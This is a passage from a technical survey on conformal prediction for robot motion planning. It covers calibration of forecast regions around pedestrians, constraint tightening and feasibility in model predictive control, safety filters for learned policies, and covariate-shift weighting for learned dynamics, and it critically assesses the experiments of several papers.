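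A higher rank enlarges the discs more when the errors have a heavier tail. Moving from rank 901 to rank 943 increases the radius by about 11% for the Gaussian errors described above, and by about 31% if the tail falls as 1/r². Long and colleagues make the same point about small calibration sets, where the largest scores can lie far apart. They consider adding a fixed margin to the ordinary quantile instead, but choosing a margin that guarantees coverage requires knowledge of the distribution that designers rarely have, so in practice they tune the margin and lose the guarantee.

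### Coverage in a particular situation

Even a calibration set that gives exactly 95% coverage can leave some situations badly covered. Suppose 4% of pedestrians are children who run, and the predictor was trained mostly on walking adults. The regions can miss every running child and about 1% of other pedestrians and still cover 95% overall. Increasing N does not help, because the threshold converges to the 95% quantile for the mixed population.

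Vovk measured the difference in error rates between classes for a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a 5% error target. Over eight random splits, the error rate averaged 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. Calibrating the two classes separately brought both rates to about 5.1%.

The same remedy works for pedestrians if the robot can assign each one to a category before it makes the forecast. The robot then compares the new walk only with calibration walks from the same category, and the rank argument applies within that category. Vovk suggests at least about 100 calibration walks per category, which for the running children would take about 2,500 recordings in total. The guarantee holds for the categories the robot assigns, so running children whom its vision system misclassifies as adults get the adult threshold.

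Finer categories cannot lead to a guarantee for every exact situation. Vovk proves that when each exact situation has probability zero, a method that achieves 95% coverage in each situation for every possible distribution must return an infinitely large region with probability at least 95%. A finite data set almost never contains the robot's exact situation, so the data cannot rule out a distribution that matches the true one except in a tiny neighbourhood of that situation, where the errors are enormous. A method that must also be valid for that distribution cannot return a bounded region. Useful guarantees for single situations therefore need assumptions about how errors vary between similar situations.

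### Regions that vary with the situation

Many predictors also estimate their own uncertainty, which a designer can use to enlarge the region when the forecast is less certain. The score is then the error divided by the predicted spread, and the threshold becomes a factor that scales every predicted spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies conformal calibration to the predicted covariance of vehicle positions, and coverage after calibration was close to the 95% target. This helps with running children if the predictor gives them a larger spread. If it predicts a small spread for them but makes large errors, their regions will be too small, even though the average guarantee still holds.

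In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use recorded driving from the nuPlan data set to calibrate prediction regions separately for different driving situations, such as intersections and roundabouts. They measure errors along the road and across it separately, so a region can be long without extending into the next lane.

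The predictor gives several possible futures, and the score uses whichever one is closest to the truth. The interval around any single forecast can therefore have less than the stated coverage, so a planner would have to consider the intervals around all the forecasts. The score also uses the closest forecast separately for each direction. A vehicle can then be close to one forecast along the road and to another across it, but lie outside the regions around both.

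Forecasting several possible futures is useful when people choose between distinct options, because a single disc covering all of them wastes space. Suppose a pedestrian at a kerb will either cross or walk on, the two positions are 4 metres apart, and the error around each is at most half a metre. A disc centred between them needs a radius of 2.5 metres and covers 19.6 square metres, including a gap that the pedestrian will not enter. Two discs with a radius of half a metre cover 1.6 square metres in total. If the score is the distance to the nearer forecast, each walk still has one score, so the rank argument applies unchanged.

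*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) builds such unions for pedestrians and vehicles. It compares them with a single box and with a union of boxes from a standard mixture model, and all three reached about the target coverage of 90%. On the ZARA2 pedestrian scene, the new regions had a volume 9.5 orders of magnitude smaller than the single box, but the volume is measured in 24 dimensions, so this is a factor of about 2.5 per dimension. On the ETH scene, the reduction relative to the single box was only two orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.2 per dimension. On the HOTEL scene, the mixture model's regions were smaller than the new ones by 3.5 orders of magnitude.

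More flexible shapes have more parameters to fit, which brings back the problem of fitting and calibrating on the same data. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates several parameters together and tests ellipses and multi-part regions for a vehicle at an intersection. With 2,000 calibration points, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, every method it compares reached the 95% target in all 500 runs, and the lowest measured coverage was 95.4%. Such a small β makes the regions larger than a 5% miss rate requires. Even with a single threshold, the exact condition gives average coverage of about 97%.

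## Conformal regions as constraints in predictive control

Once a designer has calibrated a region around each forecast, the planner can treat every position in the region as possibly occupied. Lindemann and colleagues do this by constraint tightening, which makes the plan keep an extra margin from the forecast position so that the true constraint still holds when the forecast is off by up to the conformal threshold.

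### The tightened planning problem

Safety requires c(x, y) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's position and y is the pedestrian's. For the delivery robot, c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5. The function c has Lipschitz constant L in y if moving the pedestrian by d metres changes c by at most Ld. For this distance constraint, L = 1.

Let Ŷ(k|t) be the forecast made at step t for a later step k, and C(k|t) the threshold for that forecast. At each step t, the planner minimises its cost subject to the robot's dynamics, its input limits and

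c(xₖ, Ŷ(k|t)) ≥ L·C(k|t) for k = t + 1, …, t + H.

With a threshold of 0.3 m, the robot has to plan to stay at least 0.8 m from the forecast position. The designer computes the thresholds before deployment, so extra recordings do not make the planning problem larger. The problem is nonconvex, but a local optimum is enough because the guarantee requires only that the plan satisfy the constraints.

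The Lipschitz margin is exact for distances but can be far too large for other functions. For example, ‖x − y‖² − 0.25 ≥ 0 describes the same safe positions as before. But if distances can reach 10 m, L is 20, so a threshold of 0.3 m gives a margin of 6, and the robot has to stay 2.5 m from the forecast instead of 0.8 m. *When Environments Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring c to be non-negative for every position in the region.

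### Open-loop and closed-loop guarantees

Suppose the robot plans all T steps at the start and never replans. Lindemann and colleagues prove that if this open-loop problem has a solution, the robot meets its safety constraint at every step with probability at least 1 − ε. When every forecast error is within its threshold, the following holds at each step k:

0 ≤ c(xₖ, Ŷ(k|0)) − L·C(k|0) (by the planner's constraint)

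≤ c(xₖ, Yₖ) + L·‖Yₖ − Ŷ(k|0)‖ − L·C(k|0) (by the Lipschitz constant)

≤ c(xₖ, Yₖ) (because the error is at most C(k|0)).

Each threshold allows a risk of ε/T, so all T errors are within their thresholds with probability at least 1 − ε.

In closed loop, the robot replans at every step. The model has no noise in the robot's motion, so the next position xₜ₊₁ is exactly the planned one. The plan made at step t keeps xₜ₊₁ far enough from Ŷ(t+1|t) that, by the same inequalities, it is safe if the one-step-ahead error is within C(t+1|t). The whole driven trajectory is therefore safe if all T one-step-ahead errors are within their thresholds, and this again happens with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound covers the whole trajectory, whereas Safe Horizon MPC bounds the risk of each plan.

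The closed-loop proof does not use the regions further ahead. A designer could shrink them without weakening the bound, as long as every planning problem still had a solution. They are useful because they make the robot less likely to reach a position from which no permitted plan exists.

The robot's position depends on what the pedestrian has done so far. This is harmless, since the inequalities hold for every position x, and the planner can use the same thresholds throughout the mission. The thresholds would be invalid if the robot changed how pedestrians walk, so the proof assumes that it does not. Lindemann and colleagues consider this assumption approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

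### Experiments in two simulators

The first experiment uses pedestrians simulated with ORCA, a rule by which moving agents avoid one another. A recurrent neural network forecasts the positions of three pedestrians over 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. It was trained on 2,000 trajectories, and another 2,000 were used for calibration. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), the pedestrians stayed within all the regions computed at the start. This exceeds the 95% target, as is typical when separate thresholds are combined through Boole's inequality.

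Replanning reduced the average cost by 11%, from 414 to 367.1, because the robot could take a more direct path once the regions had shrunk. Lindemann and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred in this experiment. In the run they plot, they set the required distance to zero, so the constraint could not have been violated however the pedestrians moved. The experiment therefore supports the regions' coverage and the benefit of replanning, but it does not test the collision bound.

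The second experiment simulates a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car replans twice a second for 30 seconds, or 60 steps, and each plan covers 10 steps. Planning the whole mission at the start was impossible because the regions were too large. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, the controller violated the safety constraint in one of 100 test runs.

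Lindemann and colleagues present this result as confirming their theorem, but three changes to the method mean that the theorem does not cover the controller they tested:

- They computed the thresholds for a 30-step mission, which allows a risk of 0.05/30 per step. Over 60 steps, these risks add up to 10% instead of 5%.
- They noticed that thresholds for the same number of steps ahead were similar throughout the mission, and used the smallest of them everywhere. At any step whose own threshold was larger, the region may miss more often than the calibration allows. Using the largest would have been safe.
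- They added slack variables, because the car in CARLA does not move exactly as the planner's model predicts. The proof does not apply at steps where the slack is in use, and they do not report how often that was.

They chose 30 steps because calibration data were limited, but by the rank formula, 1,199 trajectories are enough for finite thresholds over 60 steps. With 1,500 trajectories, extending the regions to 60 steps would have made each threshold the largest recorded error instead of the second largest, and the regions would have covered the full mission at 95%.

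The 100 runs are better evidence for this controller than the theorem is. If the runs are independent, one violation in 100 supports a failure rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence. That figure applies to simulated pedestrians who followed prerecorded trajectories and so could not react to the car.

### When the planning problem has no solution

The closed-loop theorem assumes that the planning problem has a solution at every step. Whether it does depends on the pedestrians, so this is a condition on a random event. Let F be the event that every problem in the mission is feasible. Within F, a collision can happen only if some one-step-ahead error exceeds its threshold, which has probability at most ε. Therefore

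P( collision and F ) ≤ ε, and so P( collision | F ) ≤ ε / P(F).

With ε = 5%, the failure rate among feasible missions is at most 5.6% if 90% of missions stay feasible, and at most 10% if half do. These bounds can be reached. Suppose half of all pedestrians walk straight at the robot, the predictor forecasts this correctly, and their conformal regions leave no permitted plan. Another 5% of pedestrians step into the robot's path without warning while the planning problem is still feasible, and the robot collides with them. These collisions occur in 5% of all missions, which is 10% of the feasible ones.

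An operator also has to count missions in which the problem becomes infeasible. The collision rate over all missions is at most ε plus the probability that the problem becomes infeasible and a collision follows. With ε = 5%, if 10% of missions become infeasible and the robot's emergency manoeuvre fails in half of them, the total can reach 10%. Braking is not always a safe manoeuvre. In the earlier simulations of Safe Horizon MPC, the robot froze in a pedestrian's path.

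Lindemann and colleagues argue that feasibility is a reasonable assumption because regions usually shrink as the time they cover approaches. But regions also move when the forecast is updated. Suppose the robot has to finish at the 7 m mark on a pavement, and the first forecast places the pedestrian between 2 and 6 m at that time. One step later, the new region runs from 5 to 8 m. It is smaller than the old one, but it contains the robot's destination, so the problem has become infeasible.

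Later planners often keep the feasibility assumption. The closed-loop theorem in *When Environments Shift* requires the problem to be feasible at every step. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) also assumes feasibility, although it gives the most dangerous obstacles the most accurate predictors, which should make those obstacles' regions smaller.

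### Keeping the old regions

In the pavement example, the earlier region remains informative. If both regions are correct, the pedestrian will be between 5 and 6 m, and the 7 m mark is safe after all. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, use this observation to obtain recursive feasibility. Their planner always plans to the end of the mission, so its horizon shrinks by one step each time. A planned position is acceptable if it clears at least one of the regions issued so far for that step:

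max over s = 0, …, t of [ c(xₖ, Ŷ(k|s)) − L·C(k|s) ] ≥ 0.

The blocked area for step k is then the intersection of all the blocked areas issued for that step, so it can only shrink as new forecasts arrive. If the robot has a permitted plan now, the rest of that plan will still be permitted at the next step. By induction, if a permitted plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

The safety proof now requires every region to be correct, because the planner may rely on any of them. A 20-step mission has 210 regions, one for each pair of a forecast time and a later step. Stamouli and colleagues therefore extend the single weighted score of Yu and colleagues to all the pairs, so that one threshold makes all the regions correct at once with probability at least 1 − ε.

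They tested the method on a simulated robot among three pedestrians, with a 90% target and 610 calibration trajectories. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 within those of the 2023 method, from which they conclude that the new regions are tighter. A single score calibrated at 90% should contain about 900 of 1,000 trajectories, so the count of 973 was probably based on only some of the 210 regions, or else the test trajectories were easier to forecast than the calibration ones.

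The feasibility comparison consists of one run, in which the robot had to reach a target at step 20. With the 2023 planner, a new forecast at step 2 placed the target inside a conformal region, and the problem became infeasible. The new planner classified the target as safe throughout. This run illustrates the theorem, but it does not show how often the problem becomes infeasible with the 2023 planner.

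The theorem still requires a solution at the start, when the robot must plan the whole mission with the least accurate forecasts. In the CARLA experiment, no such plan existed. A delivery robot can wait at the kerb until one does, which is usually safer than getting stuck halfway across the road. But starting only when a plan exists also selects a subset of missions, which loosens the bound on failures. If a plan exists at the start of 80% of missions, the failure rate among those missions is at most 5%/0.8, or 6.25%.

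The planning problem also remains feasible after a forecast has failed. Suppose the pedestrian in the example heads for the 7 m mark. The planner may continue towards the same place, because the first region still permits it. The guarantee's 5% failure probability covers this case, but a designer would probably want to override the plan once a pedestrian has left an earlier region.

For linear systems with random disturbances, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) achieves recursive feasibility by continuing each plan from the previously planned state instead of the measured one and adding a final control step that keeps the state in a safe set.

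### Tasks with deadlines

Some tasks cannot be checked one step at a time. Yu and colleagues consider tasks written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with time limits. In one of their simulations, a heating controller has to bring the temperature of a hall to within 5°C of the temperatures in two meeting rooms within four minutes, then keep it there for an hour. The occupants of the meeting rooms set those temperatures, so the controller has to forecast them.

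A single Lipschitz constant for such a task would be very conservative, so Yu and colleagues check the worst case over the regions with a mixed-integer program. They also adopt the rule that a plan need satisfy only one of the regions issued so far. That rule no longer guarantees feasibility, because past steps remain part of the task. If a meeting room's temperature leaves its region at minute 20, the task for that hour may already be impossible to satisfy. They prove instead that an initially feasible problem stays feasible with probability at least 1 − ε.

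The tests used ε = 15% and 1,000 simulated runs for each version of the program. One version requires only that the controller complete the task, and the other also maximises the margin by which it does so.

| Program | Feasible at start | Feasible throughout | Task completed, of runs feasible at start | Mean computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 999 | 986 | 98.7% | 5.9 s |
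| Maximises the margin | 923 | 890 | 96.4% | 147 s |

The completion rates equal the share of runs that stayed feasible, which suggests that the controller failed only when the program became infeasible. In the version that maximises the margin, planning once at the start succeeded in all 927 feasible runs, more often than replanning did. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of solving the nonconvex program at every step. In a second test, in which one robot followed another, every run stayed feasible and completed its task.

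### Safety filters for learned policies

A robot may already have a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error and provides no safety bound. A safety filter changes such a controller's actions when they look dangerous. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) train a neural network as a safety filter in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*. The network takes the forecasts, the conformal thresholds and the trajectory that the original policy would follow over the next seven steps, and outputs actions that should stay close to that trajectory while avoiding the conformal regions.

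A network cannot enforce constraints as an optimiser can. Training penalises the filter for entering a region but does not rule it out, and Strawn and colleagues state their guarantee only for a filter that satisfies the constraints. In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, it gave these results:

| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
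| Learned policy with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter prevented about four-fifths of the learned policy's collisions and delayed the policy by less than a second. A filter based on Gaussian uncertainty took 10.1 seconds with the same policy. The remaining collision rate of 1% matches the chosen ε, but the calibration does not explain the match. For ε = 0.01 and 80 steps, the rank formula needs 7,999 calibration trajectories. Strawn and colleagues had 1,000, so the correct thresholds would have been infinite. Even using the largest of the 1,000 errors at each step as the threshold would support a bound no tighter than 8% over the mission.

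Other work uses conformal prediction at different points in a learned controller. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) calibrates the rule by which a filter switches from the original policy to a safe one. The paper bounds the long-run rate at which the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong, and calls this a soft guarantee. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy uncertainty estimates during training so that it can learn when to keep its distance.

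### Regions that fill the free space

Requiring the robot to avoid a 95% region is stricter than requiring a 95% probability of no collision. Suppose the forecast error at some step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction. The 95% disc then has a radius of 0.49 m, and the robot may come within 0.99 m of the forecast position. At that distance, a collision requires the pedestrian to be at least 0.49 m off the forecast in the robot's direction, which has a probability of 0.7%. The other errors that fall outside the disc do not bring the pedestrian close enough to the robot to collide.

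In *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, Shin, Lee and Yang (2025) count only the forecast errors that compromise safety. If the robot always passes on the left, for example, only errors to the left matter. For Gaussian errors, the 95% margin then falls from 2.45 to 1.64 standard deviations.

Large regions can also stop the robot altogether. Trautman and Krause described this freezing robot problem for crowded spaces in 2010. If a pedestrian is in the middle of a pavement 4 m wide and the robot has to stay half a metre away, a disc with a radius of 1.5 m blocks the whole pavement. If the standard deviation of the error grows by 0.1 m with each step ahead, separate thresholds for a 20-step mission block the pavement from the fifth step of the forecast onwards. One weighted score for the whole walk blocks it from the seventh step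 if errors persist. The robot can plan to pass only if it can get past before the pavement is blocked. Waiting within a plan does not help, because the regions for later steps are larger.

Replanning helps if the robot can get close enough that passing takes only a few steps, but in a dense crowd another pedestrian's region may block the way by then. A designer can make the regions smaller by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which presents a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates each step of the horizon separately and notes that a guarantee for the whole horizon would require larger radii.

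*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows that hard constraints can perform poorly in a crowd. It compares a new planner with ACP-MPC, which adjusts conformal regions online and forbids the robot from entering them. In simulation, the robot had to cross a 10 m square against a stream of eight pedestrians. ACP-MPC kept collisions low but never reached the goal within the time limit. It took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for the new planner.

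CoCoNav's planner treats the conformal regions as soft constraints, so it can always produce a plan. A separate check then tests the whole plan against the regions. If the plan fails, the robot looks for a manoeuvre that passes the same check, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that step as uncertified.

Guo and colleagues include these uncertified steps in their bound. The long-run share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone is at most the chosen miss rate, plus the share of steps with no certified action or with a pedestrian the sensors did not detect. They do not report how often the robot had no certified action. The bound is also an average over time, so it has the same weakness for collisions as the time-averaged scenario bound.

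In a separate test with eight pedestrians walking in random directions, the planner without the check on average took 26.8 seconds and came within 0.52 m of a pedestrian. Adding the check raised these figures to 28.8 seconds and 0.56 m. A version that enforced the regions through very high penalties took 46.8 seconds and came within 0.65 m. With the regions from ACP-MPC, the planner reached the goal in two of ten runs and collided in one. With CoCoNav's regions, it reached the goal in all ten but collided in two. Ten runs are too few to compare collision rates, but they do show that oversized regions can keep a robot from finishing its task.

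## Conformal error bounds for learned dynamics

The conformal planners above assume that the robot moves exactly as planned. If it carries a heavy load or drives on a wet pavement, its own motion is uncertain too, and a designer may have to learn a model of it from data. Let f(x, u) be the true next state when the robot applies input u in state x, and let f̂ be the learned model. The one-step model error is

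δ(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

A designer can record these errors and calibrate a region for them. But the error depends on the state and the input, and the controller influences both. Errors recorded under an old controller are therefore not exchangeable with errors under a new one, even if the robot and the pavement stay the same.

Suppose a cautious controller drives fast 20% of the time, and the designer records one step from each of 100 separate runs, giving 80 slow steps and 20 fast ones. The model's errors are below 2 cm on slow steps and above 2 cm on fast ones. For ε = 10%, the conformal threshold is the 91st smallest error, which is the 11th smallest of the 20 fast-step errors. A new planner then uses the model to save time and drives fast 80% of the time. The region still covers every slow step but only 11/21 of the fast ones on average, so coverage falls from 90% to 62%.

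### Linear systems: deviations that ignore the plan

For linear dynamics with random noise, the designer can avoid this problem completely. Let the next state be Ax + Bu + δ, where the matrices A and B are known and the noise δ does not depend on x or u. The designer splits the state into a planned part z and a deviation e, and applies the input u = v + Ke, where v is the planned input and K is a fixed feedback gain. The two parts then evolve separately:

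zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Bvₜ and eₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₜ + δₜ.

The plan does not appear in the second equation, so a recorded noise sequence produces the same deviations under every plan, and one calibration is valid for all of them.

In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) use the largest deviation over the whole mission as the score and tighten the planner's constraints by the resulting threshold. As with pedestrian forecasts, each trajectory gives one score, so 19 noise sequences are enough for a 5% bound. They choose K on separate training data, as designers do for the weights in a trajectory score.

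They also propose an indirect method, which calibrates an ellipsoid around the noise and then computes a gain and a second ellipsoid that the deviation cannot leave while the noise stays in the first. They tested both methods on a simulated system with two states over 100 steps, using 100 noise sequences for training, 100 for calibration and a 95% target. In 10,000 new simulations, the direct method kept the state within its limits 99.11% of the time, and the indirect method always did. The direct method probably exceeds its target because a large deviation pushes the state past a limit only if it points towards that limit when the plan is close to it.

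Vlahakis and colleagues compare this with a 2012 scenario method that also optimises how each input responds to every earlier disturbance. Over 100 steps, that method has up to 9,900 coefficients to optimise, so the theory requires at least 274,479 scenarios even at a low confidence level. The solver took 10 minutes with 100 scenarios and had not finished after an hour with 1,000. Conformal calibration on 274,479 sequences took less than 7 minutes. Most of this difference comes from fixing the gain K before calibration. With K fixed, a scenario program for the radius alone has one variable and needs only 270 sequences for ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶.

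The separation also holds under replanning if each new plan continues from the previously planned state. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* uses this to prove a bound for the whole executed trajectory. The measured state still influences the plan through the cost function. The noise may be correlated over time, as long as the recorded sequences are independent.

Both papers assume that A and B are known exactly. If the designer's estimates are off by ΔA and ΔB, the one-step error becomes δ + ΔA·x + ΔB·u, which again depends on where the robot goes. Nonlinear dynamics cause the same difficulty, as one line of algebra shows:

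eₜ₊₁ = [ f̂(zₜ + eₜ, vₜ + Keₜ) − f̂(zₜ, vₜ) ] + δ(zₜ + eₜ, vₜ + Keₜ).

When f̂ is linear, the plan cancels and the bracket reduces to (A + BK)eₜ. Otherwise the bracket generally still depends on z and v. For example, a robot that points 10° away from its planned heading drifts sideways by 17 cm per second at 1 m/s and by 52 cm per second at 3 m/s. Deviations recorded on slow plans therefore underestimate those on fast plans.

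### Weighting the calibration errors

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for a change in the distribution of a predictor's inputs when the distribution of the outcome given those inputs stays the same. For learned dynamics, the predictor's inputs are the state and control input, X = (x, u), and the outcome is the next state. Each calibration point gets a weight w(X), the likelihood ratio of the new distribution of X to the old one. If the new controller visits a situation four times as often as the old controller did, errors recorded there count four times as much.

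The conformal threshold for a new point X is the smallest C for which the calibration scores no greater than C carry at least 1 − ε of the total weight. The total includes the new point's weight w(X), which the method places at infinity because the new score is unknown. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary rank formula.

The proof also generalises the rank argument. Each of the N + 1 points is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, instead of with equal probability, so the weighted quantile covers the new score with probability at least 1 − ε.

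In the example, slow steps get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and fast steps a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a new fast step, the total weight is 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 + 4 = 104, so the errors at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 90% of that, or 93.6. The slow steps contribute 20, and reaching the remaining 73.6 requires 19 of the 20 fast errors. Coverage on fast steps rises to 19/21, and overall coverage rises to 92%.

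The weights leave the designer with less usable data. A common formula for the effective sample size is

( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is about 31 for these 100 steps. If the old controller had driven fast in only two of the 100 steps, each fast step would have a weight of 40, and a new fast step would hold 40/140 = 29% of the total weight. The threshold would be infinite, since two fast steps cannot support a 90% bound for a robot that mostly drives fast. If the old controller had never driven fast, no weights could repair the calibration.

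Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on aerofoil noise measurements with a 90% coverage target. After an artificial shift in the data, coverage was 82.2% with ordinary calibration and 90.8% with weighted calibration. Coverage varied more across data splits with weighted calibration, by the same amount as with ordinary calibration on a sample of the effective size.

### Estimating the weights for a new controller

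The designer rarely knows the likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives probability p that a point is new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Training the classifier requires examples of the states and inputs that the new controller visits, but not the resulting errors. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the aerofoil test.

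Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply this to a change of controller. They show that the ratio is how much more often the new controller visits a state, multiplied by how much more likely it is to choose the given input there. If the weights are estimated, coverage falls short of its target by at most the total variation distance between the new controller's true distribution and the one the weights imply.

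Their test uses 192 recorded one-step movements of a real robot arm and a fixed model that predicts features of the next camera image. They draw 500 calibration movements mostly from the smaller ones and the test movements mostly from the larger ones, where the model is less accurate.

| Total variation distance between calibration and test | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective sample size |
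|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Capping the weights at 5 in the last case raised the effective sample size to 125 but reduced coverage to 83.8%. The weights are easy to estimate in this test because the shift depends on one known feature and the classifier has the correct form for it. No new controller ran on the arm, and the guarantee covers one step at a time.

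Predictive control makes the likelihood ratio harder to obtain because a planner usually computes one exact input for each state. If the recorded inputs vary continuously, they match that input with probability zero, so the ratio does not exist. A designer would have to randomise the planner's inputs slightly, or compute the weights from a coarser feature, such as speed, that captures everything relevant to the error.

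The new distribution must also be fixed independently of the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. A planner that uses a conformal region violates this condition because the calibration errors determine the region, which affects the plan and therefore the states the robot visits.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that needs no likelihood ratio. The designer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration point without looking at the data, and the new point gets a weight of 1. If the scores are independent, coverage is at least

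1 − ε − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ TV(Sᵢ, S),

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of point i, and Sᵢ and S are the distributions of its score and the new one. Points that resemble the new one should therefore get more weight. The bound holds for any shift, but it gives a number only if the designer can limit the total variation distances.

### Ellipsoids around the next state

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use this bound to plan for robots that have to leave the region where their model was trained. They train one neural network as the model f̂ and a second one to output a covariance matrix M(x, u), which estimates the size and direction of the model's errors. For a planned state z and input v, a calibration error δᵢ gets the score

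sᵢ = √( δᵢᵀ M(z, v)⁻¹ δᵢ ).

The region for the next state is an ellipsoid around the forecast f̂(z, v). The matrix M(z, v) sets its shape, and the weighted threshold sets its scale. Calibration point i has weight ρ^dᵢ, where dᵢ is its distance from the planned state and input and ρ is at most 1.

Every score uses the covariance at the planned point, so multiplying M(z, v) by a constant leaves the region unchanged, because the scores and the threshold shrink by the same factor that would enlarge the ellipsoid. The second network therefore controls only the region's shape. The region's size can adapt to the situation only through the weights and new data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans with a model learned from camera images, instead divides each calibration error by the covariance at that error's own state and input, so its regions grow where the network predicts larger errors.

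The weights in the car experiments adapt very little. With ρ = 0.97, a calibration point 10 units from the planned point still has 74% of the weight of one at the planned point. Most points are at least about that far away, because speed, turning rate and acceleration each range from −10 to 10 in the data. With 10,000 calibration points, the threshold becomes infinite only if the robot is about 138 units from all of them. Adaptation comes more from new data, since the planner adds each error it observes to the calibration set.

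### Tubes from system level synthesis

A bound on each one-step error does not yet say how far the robot can stray over a whole plan. System level synthesis (SLS), a method from robust control, optimises the plan together with the feedback that corrects deviations from it. For each earlier step j and later step k, a matrix Φₖⱼ describes how a model error at step j affects the state at step k. It starts as the matrix that maps the unit ball onto the ellipsoid for step j. The linearised dynamics and the chosen feedback then carry it forward:

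Φₖ₊₁,ⱼ = AₖΦₖⱼ + BₖΨₖⱼ,

where Ψₖⱼ is the feedback response, and Aₖ and Bₖ are the derivatives of f̂ along the plan. Adding up the ellipsoids from all earlier errors gives the set of states the robot can reach at step k, and these sets together form a tube around the plan. The planner tightens each constraint by the width of the tube in the relevant direction.

In one dimension, suppose each step adds an error of up to 2 cm. If errors simply accumulate, the tube's radius after 15 steps is 30 cm. With feedback that halves the deviation at every step, the radius never exceeds 4 cm. Unlike the linear method, SLS recomputes the tube for every plan, so the planner can choose a route where the errors are smaller or easier to correct. But SLS has to allow for the worst combination of errors within the ellipsoids.

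### The coverage theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that all T model errors along a plan stay within their ellipsoids with probability at least 1 − Σσₖ. The miss probability σₖ for step k has three parts:

- the chosen miss rate, which is 0.1/15 in the experiments, for plans of 15 steps;
- the coverage gap from Barber and colleagues' bound;
- a term proportional to the width of the tube, because the robot may be anywhere in the tube while the ellipsoid was computed for the planned state.

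When the robot replans, only the first step of each plan counts, and the third term is zero because the robot knows its current state. The other two terms add up over the mission. Even without a coverage gap, the bound on the failure probability is 20% after 30 plans and reaches 100% after 150.

To bound the coverage gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the score distributions at two points is at most a constant L times the distance between the points. If the calibration points are on average 10 units away, the gap is at most 20L per step. For these bounds to total at most ten percentage points over 15 steps, L has to be below about 0.00033. Srinivasan and colleagues do not estimate L for their vehicles, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for the experiments. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex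 Programming* (2025) makes a similar assumption within small regions of the state space and calibrates each region separately.

The assumption also fits poorly with their deterministic model of the system. In that model, the error at a given state and input is a single value, so the total variation distance between the error distributions at two points is 1 whenever the errors differ, however close the points are. The assumption is more plausible for a real system with noise.

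The theorem also requires the calibration data to be independent of the states and inputs that the robot visits. Using the ellipsoids to steer the robot breaks this condition, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding errors observed online may break it too. Their implementation leaves out the margin for linearisation error, which they report to be small in practice.

### Driving and flying outside the training data

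The simulations compare three planners. The first uses the learned model with no added margin, the second uses a ball of fixed shape for the model error, and the third uses the learned ellipsoids. In the "friction car" test, the car must cross a band that is missing from the training data, where an extra force steers it towards an obstacle. The quadcopter must fly around a sphere surrounded by a thin shell, also missing from the data, where a force pulls it downwards.

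| Test, 10 runs each | Successes: no margin | Successes: ball | Successes: ellipsoids | Planning time: no margin → ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar region | 10 | 10 | 10 | 53 → 127 ms |
| Friction car | 8 | 9 | 10 | 54 → 130 ms |
| Quadcopter | 4 | not reported | 8 | 63 → 222 ms |

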